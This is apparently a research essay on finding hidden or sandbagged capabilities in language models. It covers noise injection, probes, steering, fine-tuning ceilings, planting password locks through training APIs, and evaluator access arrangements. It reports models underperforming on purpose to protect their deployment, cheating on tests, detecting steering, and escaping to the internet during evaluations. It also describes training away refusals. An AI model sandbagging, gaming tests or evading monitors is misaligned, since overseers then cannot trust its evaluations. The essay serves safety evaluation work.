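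These ratios can exaggerate how much skill came back. If a model deliberately gets 90% of four-option questions wrong and noise reduces it to guessing, its score rises from 10% to 25%, a ratio of 2.5 with no skill recovered. Something like this may have happened in Niyigaba and colleagues' tests, where noise raised Llama 3.3's score on hazardous-knowledge questions from 14.5% to 24.7%. The ratio also ignores the model's full ability. If noise raises a score from 5% to 25% and the password raises it to 50%, the ratio is 5 but the recovery fraction is 0.44.

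Mistral Large is the most interesting case because guessing can't explain its results and nobody told it to fail. The researchers asked it to do its best on school maths problems that required written solutions. Before each problem, it read a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. It then solved two-thirds of 30 problems, and in some of its reasoning it planned to give a wrong answer to protect its deployment. Two noisy copies solved all 30 and never mentioned the note. The noise may just have made the model pay less attention to the note, much as SFT made gpt-oss-20b less obedient, but the result still showed that the model could solve the problems.

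Noise was much less successful in later tests on password-locked models. It recovered at most 3% of the gap on Le and colleagues' eleven models, and accuracy was about 16% on the two password-locked Mistral models that Niyigaba and colleagues tested. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers chose their results. Tice and colleagues kept the best of about 500 noisy copies, so a rare lucky copy would make a large difference to their result. It would have very little effect on the result of Niyigaba and colleagues, who used separate questions to choose the amount of noise and averaged over five trials.

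Taylor and colleagues tried noise after their auditing game had ended, when they knew which models were sandbagging. On tasks where Cedar and Oak were underperforming, the best score under noise averaged 1.094 times the score without it. On tasks where the models performed well, the average was 1.038. A model that scores 40% without noise would reach 43.8% at the first ratio and 41.5% at the second. Under noise, models that had only been prompted to sandbag typically doubled their scores.

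The difference between 1.094 and 1.038 was statistically significant but would have been very hard to use, because the ratios varied widely between tasks and Cedar's scores often rose under noise even with the password. Tice and colleagues suggested that the gains from noise are distinctive enough to interpret without an honest model for comparison. That was reasonable for their prompted models but looks wrong for Cedar and Oak. Training on one demonstration was stronger and took fewer resources.

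### Probes and sparse autoencoders in the auditing game

Probes gave the blue team its best evidence in the phase without training, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on it. To build a probe, the team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, showed it true and false statements, and trained the probe to tell the two conditions apart. On most tests, the probe indicated more deception in Cedar than in the trusted Llama model. The researchers later confirmed that the probe's score fell when they supplied the password.

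The team's caution was understandable, because the probes also produced false alarms. The red team had trained Baobab, a harmless model, to use double negatives and repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, and both habits set off the probe. Maple, another harmless model, looked suspicious until the team compared its scores with a larger sample of ordinary conversation. On Oak, the probe's scores made no sense. When the team told Oak to sandbag, the probe's deception score did not rise, so the team knew to ignore that probe.

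After the game, the researchers trained probes on examples of prompted sandbagging, which seemed closer to what they were looking for, but these probes did no better. They responded to Cedar on hacking and tic-tac-toe but missed its sandbagging on reasoning puzzles, and they missed Oak entirely. Le and colleagues found a similar limit when they used their vector as a probe. It separated sandbagging from honest answers almost perfectly when only the subject of the questions changed, but did slightly worse than chance when the kind of lock changed.

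The researchers also examined Cedar and Oak with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, and another model labels each feature based on text that activates it. Some of the most active features in Cedar and Oak had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal. Another feature, labeled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be incorrect, was not among the most active, but it was more active in Cedar during tests than during ordinary conversation.

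But an honest model can look just as suspicious. In the original Llama model, the most active feature during the tests was labelled as relating to explanations of why an unethical request could not be fulfilled, although the model had not refused anything. A blue team could easily have mistaken this for sandbagging. The researchers disagreed about whether the method would have helped. An evaluator could learn more by suppressing a suspicious feature and measuring whether the score rises, which Taylor and colleagues suggest as future work.

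### Steering against awareness of being tested

If a model underperforms because it recognises a test, an evaluator could try steering it to treat the test as ordinary use, with test questions and natural conversations as the contrasting prompts. Hua and colleagues did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). Le and colleagues describe that work as changing a model's disposition rather than recovering a hidden capability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* applies the approach to six open-weight models with up to 49 billion parameters, and uses GPT-5.4 to judge how much they talk about being tested.

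A model that stops mentioning the test may still have recognised it. If it was already performing at its full ability, removing its awareness of the test won't raise its score. To learn about capability, an evaluator has to compare task scores with and without steering, preferably on a model whose true ability she knows.

Le and colleagues tested this by using reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. The model scored 85% on ordinary prompts and 4% on prompts that looked like evaluations, including ones worded differently from those in training. Grafting activations from ordinary prompts into the model's processing of evaluation-like prompts closed about 99% of the gap. Counteracting the effect of the test brought out a hidden capability here, but only because the researchers had trained the model to hide it when the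 prompt looked like a test. When they trained models to underperform in freely written answers, grafting failed in three out of four cases.

Models may also be able to notice the steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect vectors added to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms. Detection did not help the models resist steering, and on one set of factual questions they became easier to steer. The immediate concern is therefore more that a model might treat steering as another sign of a test than that it could counteract it.

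### Checking a fine-tuning result

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score on a test from 40% to 60%. The evaluator doesn't know how much of the gain the model learned from the demonstrations. If a copy of the original model with random noise added also scores 60%, on questions she didn't use to choose that copy, she has good reason to think the original model already had the skill, because the noise contains no information about the task.

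Finding no gain is much weaker evidence than finding one. If noise produced a clear gain in half of all models with a hidden skill and in one in 20 honest models, a gain would be ten times as likely when the model is hiding something. No gain would be only about twice as likely when the model is honest. Results on password-locked models suggest that the detection rate is well below half for some kinds of lock, which would make finding no gain even less informative.

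Adding noise to the weights could also help when nobody can demonstrate a task but a grader can recognise success. An evaluator with the weights could sample answers from many noisy copies of the model. If the original model never succeeds but one noisy copy succeeds 2% of the time, 5,000 attempts with that copy would yield about 100 successful answers, which she could use to train the original model. Jang and colleagues' strongly locked model would be a good one to try this on, because small amounts of noise temporarily improved its programming while reinforcement learning alone did not. An API customer could run the final training step on many services, but she could not make the noisy copies.

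## What can an evaluator conclude from fine-tuning through an API alone?

A score after fine-tuning sets a lower limit on what a model can do. If a model solves 31% of a set of hacking problems after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it can solve at least about 31% of such problems with that much training, even if the evaluator couldn't use other methods. The score sets an upper limit only if she also assumes something about how much skill her method misses. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has found might bring it out. A training method that an API customer can't use might also bring it out.

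Even the lower limit depends on the successes being genuine. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but fell to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tests.

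The lower limit also applies to the tuned model, which may have learned part of the skill from the demonstrations. The limit is still useful for a model that users can fine-tune themselves, and Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for evaluating such models.

### Calculating a ceiling

Suppose a model solves 22% of the problems when prompted and 31% after SFT, and its developer would treat it as dangerous at 50%. If we treat the prompted score as the locked score, we can rearrange the formula for the recovery fraction (the share of the hidden gap that a method closes) to get

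full score = prompted score + gain / recovery fraction

The evaluator doesn't know the recovery fraction for this model, but she may know how SFT did on models with planted locks. Suppose it recovered at least 0.6 of the gap on all of them. If it does at least as well here,

full score ≤ 22 + 9/0.6 = 37%

This is 13 points below the danger threshold. The model could reach 50% only if SFT had recovered just 9 of 28 hidden points, a fraction of about 0.32. SFT recovered a much larger fraction on most locked models, but on the circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built, it recovered at most 0.19. At that rate, the ceiling would be 69%.

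Sampling error matters too, because dividing by 0.6 magnifies it. If each score comes from a separate set of 100 problems, the 37% has a standard error of about 8 points, and the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the ceiling is below about 50%. With 400 problems in each set, that upper bound falls to about 44%.

The ceiling also applies only to the tools and budget the evaluator used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that elicitation by fine-tuning doesn't measure what a model could gain from better tools, from software that lets it act as an agent, or from a very large training run that teaches it new skills. In a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills, cited in OpenAI's playbook, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe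 such a result as a lower bound.

### Where the calculation breaks

Suppose SFT has no effect, and the model scores 22% before and after. The gain is zero, so the formula gives a ceiling of 22% whether the recovery fraction is 0.9 or 0.01. An evaluator who trusted the formula would therefore take the ineffective training run as the strongest evidence that the model has no hidden capability.

This result would occur if the model had no hidden skill, but also if it had one that the training failed to reach. In the second case the recovery fraction is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and the full score could be anything. Assuming that SFT recovers at least 0.6 already excludes this case, so the evaluator can't use the resulting ceiling as evidence against it.

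The same objection applies to the original 9-point gain. Honest models also improve after SFT, as they did in the auditing game. A sandbagging model could gain 9 points by learning what a good answer looks like, without using the skill it was hiding.

An average recovery fraction can hide complete failures. If SFT recovers everything from six of ten locked models and nothing from the other four, the average is 0.6, but no single model is near 0.6. The share of models on which the method fails completely is more useful.

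For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 models hide a dangerous skill, and SFT fails completely on 40 of those 100, so they show no gain. Suppose 720 of the other 900 models show no gain either. Then 40 of the 760 models without a gain have the hidden skill, or about 5%, compared with 10% before the test. If SFT failed completely on only two of the 100, the figure would be about 0.3%. The absence of a gain can therefore be good evidence that a skill is absent, but only if the evaluator has reason to think that complete failures are rare.

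### Planting a lock through the same service

An API customer could estimate the failure rate by hiding a harmless skill in the closed model and trying to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues planted their locks in models whose weights they held, but their recipe needs only SFT, so it should also work through a service that accepts the training file. She would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one and that the model does well, such as ordinary programming in place of hacking. Set aside separate problems for planting the lock, removing it and testing the result.
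2. Collect good answers from the model itself and poor ones from a much weaker model.
3. Run an SFT job that pairs the good answers with prompts containing a password and the poor answers with prompts that lack it.
4. Check that the password makes a large difference, since a small gap gives an imprecise recovery fraction.
5. Fine-tune the locked model without the password, using the same settings, number of demonstrations and quality of demonstrations as in the real evaluation.
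6. Calculate the recovery fraction, then repeat with other tasks and other kinds of poor answer.

If an evaluator's experts solve only 60% of the dangerous problems, their demonstrations will contain many mistakes, so the demonstrations she uses to remove the practice lock should contain a similar share. Otherwise the calibration will make SFT look better than it is.

Training a password lock takes little data, since Le and colleagues trained theirs on only 160 to 240 questions. The service must allow a second training job on an already tuned model, as Google's does. A safety screen is also unlikely to reject a file of poor answers to programming exercises.

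Testing a few locks gives only a rough idea of how often the method fails. If SFT recovers at least 0.6 of the gap on all five locks tested, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that it would fall short of 0.6 on fewer than 45% of similar locks. If it succeeds on all of 20 locks, that figure drops to 14%, but the evaluator may not have time to test 20. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

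Planting more locks wouldn't help an evaluator with kinds of hiding that she can't imitate. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses four kinds of lock on three open-weight models, created by a prompt, SFT, reinforcement learning or circuit-breaking. Any customer can plant a lock with a prompt, and most can plant one with SFT. A customer with reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) could probably plant one by writing a grader that rewards wrong answers whenever a certain cue appears. But she can't plant a circuit-broken lock, because that requires control of the activations during training, and this kind has been the hardest to remove with SFT.

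Even the password locks an evaluator trains through the API may be too easy to remove to stand in for real sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model to imitate a weaker model's full probabilities, instead of just its text, helped it avoid detection. An API customer can supply only text. If the service trains an adapter, the second fine-tuning job, meant to remove the lock, may also adjust the same small set of weights that contains it, whereas a real sandbagger's underperformance would be spread through the original model.

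Calibration is therefore most useful when SFT fails to recover programming skill that the evaluator hid herself, because she then has no grounds for setting an upper limit on the model's hacking ability. If SFT succeeds, she has shown that her data and settings can undo one way of hiding a skill in this model, which at least rules out a faulty training set-up as the reason for a low hacking score.

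### What the evaluator has to work with

How much an evaluator loses by not having the model's weights depends on whether she can demonstrate the task, whether she can grade it, and whether the provider will accept her data.

| What she has | What she can do through the API | What a low score shows | How much the missing methods matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations of the task | SFT | The skill is probably absent, if SFT also removed planted locks | Little |
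| Only a grader | RFT, or repeated sampling and SFT | Some evidence of absence, if training had varied successes to build on | Possibly a lot |
| Neither | Prompting and SFT on related tasks | Very little | Possibly a lot, but they are unreliable |
| Training data that the provider rejects | SFT on harmless tasks | Very little about a selectively hidden skill | A great deal, though plain SFT might be enough |

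An evaluator with good demonstrations can use an API to run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the method that has worked best in experiments. Steering and weight edits have mostly matched SFT or done worse, so without them she loses a second way to check her result more than she loses a higher score. She should still repeat the fine-tuning with several settings and try good prompts, since prompting has occasionally recovered more capability than SFT.

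When an evaluator has only a grader, the result of fine-tuning depends on whether the model makes good attempts. She can't tell this from an average score of 22%, because the model may solve the same 22 problems out of 100 every time and never the others. Having the weights would give her more ways to get varied attempts, but nobody has shown that these work on a model that deliberately avoids good ones. Jang and colleagues overcame that resistance with demonstrations, so an evaluator with only a grader might gain more from hiring an expert to write demonstrations than from getting the weights.

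If nobody can judge the answers, there is no score to interpret. More often, experts can mark a few dozen final answers but not the thousands of attempts that reinforcement learning needs. The customer then has to hope that SFT on a related task unlocks the skill. That approach failed on the selectively sandbagging model in the auditing game. Someone with the weights could also try noise or steering, but both have failed so often that a low score would still be hard to interpret.

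Rejected training data is a different kind of problem, because the customer knows what would probably work but isn't allowed to do it. She can run SFT on hacking demonstrations without access to gradients or activations, but only if the provider accepts the file and lets her test the resulting model. A Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of AI companies listed a "fine-tuning interface without safety gatekeeping" as its own level of access, separate from the ordinary API and from models without refusal training. For the most dangerous skills, the provider's permission may matter more than all the technical controls its service leaves out.

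### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that audits need much more than the ability to query a model. A finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't guarantee that a system is safe without further assumptions. A developer that knows the tests could also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Casper and colleagues think auditors with access to a model's internals could find direct evidence that a failure is absent. For example, a model might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to tailor its answers to the user's politics. Comparable evidence that a model lacks knowledge of pathogens would be very valuable, because it wouldn't depend on getting the model to show what it knows. But Casper and colleagues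 acknowledge that these methods are imperfect, and the false alarms from probes in the auditing game show that the methods still need much improvement.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it carries less risk than stronger forms of access, allows the same test to be used on different kinds of model, and gives results that are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access. They seem clearly to need it when testing for hidden dangerous skills, because the evaluator wants to know what someone could make the model do, and the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reliably show this.

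A fine-tuning service falls between these positions, and there is a reasonable case that it is enough for current models. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers remove possible sandbagging by training on the tested task, and Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning is effective at eliciting hidden capabilities from current models. Both teams had the weights, but a customer could repeat most of their SFT experiments without them. Those results depended on good demonstrations, so the case is strong only for skills that people can demonstrate.

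Developers have argued that they are better placed to run the most demanding tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outside assessors to review the methods and results of its attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, rather than repeat the attempt, because the work needed infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside major AI companies. The assessors' recommendations led to changes in the final training process. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, which outside assessments can complement.

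This argument is convincing for reinforcement learning with a million-dollar budget, but much less so for SFT on a few dozen demonstrations, which an outside evaluator can run in an afternoon if the company lets her. A developer also has a commercial interest in a low score. The UK AI Security Institute lists freedom from conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test, as a main benefit of independent evaluation. An outside reviewer can find mistakes in an experiment the developer ran, but may not know about one the developer decided not to run.

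Charnock and colleagues propose basing an evaluator's level of access on the stakes. They consider query access suitable for a minor update, and propose limited access to the internals, including fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, when a new model is significantly more capable. They reserve full access for cases such as when a release decision depends on the result. In their view, fine-tuning gives "a more reliable upper-bound" on capability than prompting does. That seems right, though the bound may still be unreliable.

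### How METR qualified its conclusions

In November 2025, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR had API access to two versions of the model for two weeks and could see the model's reasoning in some tests. Its account of this access does not mention fine-tuning. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

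METR relied partly on assurances from OpenAI to argue that the model couldn't do much better than this. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of these assurances and said it was assuming they were true and had not verified them.

METR thought the model could easily recognise the tests, so it also checked 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs of sandbagging. An automated monitor flagged seven, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor had earlier caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it would probably have caught a model that often wrote out plans to fail. METR concluded that significant sandbagging was unlikely, but wrote that it did not "have a great way to rule this out" and was less confident than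 it would like to be. It gave more weight to the fact that the result matched other benchmarks and what OpenAI expected from the amount of training.

METR's argument, like the 37% ceiling, combines a measured score with an assumption about what the measurement missed. METR's assumption is about what OpenAI knew and disclosed, while the ceiling depends on how SFT performed on locked models. Fine-tuning could have tested one of the assurances directly, because SFT on good demonstrations might have brought back a skill if OpenAI had suppressed it.

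In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, with access to raw reasoning and a "railfree" version. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR said none of its estimates was a robust measurement, but still judged from the long-term trend and benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve both reports before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions in response. METR also warned that future models might show fewer signs of misbehaviour because they had learned to evade monitoring, and that checking for this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

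## Can the missing signals be provided without handing over the weights?

A company can keep the weights on its own servers and still give an outside evaluator much more than an ordinary fine-tuning service does. It can let the evaluator write the training program, sell them access to earlier versions of the model, do the training for them, or bring them into its offices.

| Arrangement | What it restores | What the outsider still lacks |
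|---|---|---|
| Low-level training service | Her own loss and training loop, probabilities of text she supplies | Activations, edits to the original weights |
| Amazon Nova Forge | Her own environments and rewards, early checkpoints | Control of the weight updates, activations |
| Training by the developer | Anything the developer is willing to use | Control of the training |
| Evaluators inside the company | Internal tools and checkpoints, sometimes activations | Depends on the agreement |

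### Low-level training services

Thinking Machines, the company that ran the distillation experiments described earlier, sells a training service called Tinker. The customer writes a short program that runs on her own laptop, and Tinker does the heavy computation on its processors. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* explains the basic commands:

- `forward_backward` runs text through the model and calculates the loss and its gradient.
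- `optim_step` uses the gradient to change an adapter.
- `sample` writes answers with the current version of the model.
- `save_state` and `load_state` save a checkpoint and return to it.

Tinker's customers can use ready-made losses for SFT and policy gradients or write their own. Suppose an evaluator wants to mix demonstrations into reinforcement learning. Her program samples 16 attempts, grades them on her own machines and passes them to `forward_backward` with a policy-gradient loss. It then calls `forward_backward` again on two demonstrations with the SFT loss. Tinker adds the gradients, and one `optim_step` applies both. She could also give every token its own reward, or sample the first token at a high temperature and the rest at a normal one by calling `sample` twice.

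Tinker has no command for reading or changing activations, so customers can't use it for steering. They also can't add noise to the original weights, because `optim_step` changes only the adapter. (The server described in Together AI's *API Reference* accepts similar commands and can train all the weights.) These gaps matter little because Tinker hosts open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. A customer can download the original model and her trained weights, then steer the result on any machine large enough to run it.

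A closed-model provider could offer the same commands, and some of them would carry little risk. Together AI's server has a command that only runs text through the model, which customers can use to get token probabilities. On a closed model, one such call could replace the 740 to 2,000 queries otherwise needed to score a 200-token solution. A provider that worried about the attack Carlini and colleagues used to find a model's width could set a simple quota that blocks the attack but still allows an evaluation. At a width of 4,096, the attack needs the probabilities of more than 4,096 tokens after each of more than 4,096 prompts, or about 17 million numbers. An evaluator with 300 solutions of 200 tokens each needs 60,000.

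Custom losses are riskier because they make screening training files less effective. SFT makes the submitted text more likely, but a custom loss can make it less likely. A customer could upload only polite refusals and train the model to stop writing them. The provider would have to rely on testing the trained model, as OpenAI already does, or offer custom losses only to evaluators it trusts. The provider would probably also keep the adapter, since the dimensions of an adapter's matrices reveal the width of the model it fits.

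An evaluator using such a service could check most of the work herself, because she would see the loss at every step and know exactly what she had asked for. She would still have to trust that the model on the server was the one the company sells to everyone else.

### Amazon Nova Forge and private programmes

Nova Forge, which Amazon opened to customers in December 2025, offers checkpoints from three phases of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Mid-training usually adds more specialised material, and post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

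An evaluator could look for suppressed skills by fine-tuning one of these mid-training checkpoints and the final model on the same demonstrations, then comparing their scores. If the earlier checkpoint reached 48% and the final model 31%, post-training probably hid or damaged the skill. If the earlier checkpoint scored lower, she would learn much less, because post-training might have added some skills while hiding others.

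Nova Forge also lets customers mix Amazon's own training data with theirs. AWS says this greatly reduces the damage that training on one subject does to a model's other abilities. An evaluator might otherwise use a custom loss to limit that damage. But AWS also says the mixture preserves safety, so Amazon's data may keep restoring the refusals that an evaluator of dangerous skills is trying to remove.

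For reinforcement learning, customers can run attempts and grading on their own servers, which AWS recommends for long conversations and for graders that need more than 15 minutes. These customers have a record of every attempt, so they can tell why a score stays flat. If the model never made a good attempt, training had nothing to reinforce. If it made good attempts that never became more common, the problem is more likely in the update settings, which Amazon controls. Reading the attempts can also help customers catch a slightly wrong reward, which HKU SPACE's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026) warns can teach the wrong behaviour "while every training curve looks healthy".

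The computing cost is high. The default setup in HKU SPACE's *Deploying Multi-Turn RL Infrastructure for Amazon Nova on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* uses ten of Amazon's large machines, each with eight processors. At an assumed $4 per processor-hour, this costs $320 an hour, or about $7,700 a day, before any subscription fee. The guide calls these machines a "Restricted Instance Group", presumably because customers can run training on them but can't copy the model.

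Nova Forge's main limitation is that it trains only Amazon's models. The closest equivalents for OpenAI's models are Agent RFT and Microsoft's invitation-only service for GPT-5, which allow live tools and custom rewards but not early checkpoints or custom losses. The provider also decides who may use these services, which is awkward when a customer wants to test the provider's claims.

### Training by the developer

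A developer can also train the model on an outside evaluator's behalf. The evaluator sends training problems and a grader but keeps the test problems secret. The developer trains the model with whatever methods it has, including steering and custom reinforcement learning, and the evaluator tests the result through an API. The developer keeps the weights, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how to run a large training job.

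The simplest option is for the developer to supply a model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI did something like this when it gave METR the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also provided the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its agent software, which should have prevented some spurious failures. An evaluator can check whether a model still refuses by giving it a few hundred dangerous requests. If it refuses none of 300, she can be 95% confident that it refuses fewer than 1% of similar requests. But this test doesn't show whether the model is trying its best, and removing refusals did not raise any model's scores in the auditing game.

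Checking that a developer trained the model well is much harder. A developer that wants a low score could use a poor learning rate or stop early, and the result would look like a model without the skill. Training logs and the right to test several checkpoints would help. The evaluator could also plant a password lock through the ordinary fine-tuning service and ask the developer to remove it without the password. If the developer recovers 95% of the gap, its methods work. But it could easily tell this practice task from the dangerous one, so the result doesn't prove that it tried equally hard on both.

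In some cases the outsider only reviews the developer's work. OpenAI lists methodology reviews as one of its three main kinds of outside testing, and used one for its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss. A review costs far less than repeating the training, but the reviewer depends on the developer's account of what it ran. Confidentiality terms can also limit what the reviewer can publish. METR says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

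Versions with fewer safeguards are dangerous even when the weights stay with the developer. METR reported in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys. That key gave access only to public models, but a thief with a key to a refusal-free model could use the model until the developer noticed. The model can also cause harm by itself. OpenAI has disclosed that its models, running with reduced safeguards, reached the public internet during outside hacking evaluations, including one by the UK AI Security Institute. A developer can lower both risks by allowing access only from approved machines and cutting those machines off from the internet, though some tests need a live connection.

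### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators a place inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies also signed a White House accord that month, agreeing to work with outside assessors.

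Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can redact information in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute the redactions.

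OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
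- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

These assessments mainly concern how models behave and whether safeguards work. None of the four is explicitly meant to measure the most a model can do on a dangerous task, although Apollo's work could reveal sandbagging. Goodfire's access to internals provides a signal that no fine-tuning service offers, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

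It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI lets these evaluators train its models. METR's access at Anthropic would include fine-tuning if the risk assessment teams have it. The ban on seeing the architecture could still prevent METR from writing its own steering or training code, because loading the weights into your own program reveals how the model is built. METR could get around this with an internal tool that runs training jobs without showing those details. OpenAI has promised Apollo training checkpoints and "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That wording could include fine-tuning but doesn't guarantee it.

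Embedded evaluation takes a lot of skilled labour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. At 160 hours a month each, that is 3,840 hours, or 16 times the blue team's hours in the auditing game. The weights can stay on the company's machines, so embedding evaluators adds little risk that someone will copy the weights. The companies worry more about trade secrets, and NDTV reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

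An evaluator inside the company can much more easily find out what the developer did. She may be able to read training records and ask engineers which experiments they abandoned. OpenAI's pilot limits this access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can see OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise, which seems right given these restrictions.

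Readers outside the company still have to trust the evaluators. METR published its first findings from the new arrangement in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Similarly, METR might be able to report from an elicitation study that a model stayed below a danger threshold after extensive training, while Anthropic redacted the details other researchers would need to judge whether the training was extensive enough. METR has the right to describe the redactions, so readers can at least learn where evidence is missing.

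### Testing an open-weight model instead

An evaluator who can't get enough access to a closed model could test every method on an open-weight model of similar ability. This would show her which methods are worth requesting, but the results may not carry over to the closed model, because recovery depends heavily on how the developer suppressed the skill. Che and colleagues' unlearned models all started from the same Llama model, yet the best attacks restored far more knowledge in some than in others. Models from different companies also differ in training data, size and safety training, so recovery could vary even more between them. Even OpenAI's own gpt-oss is a poor guide to what steering or custom reinforcement learning would bring out of GPT-5.
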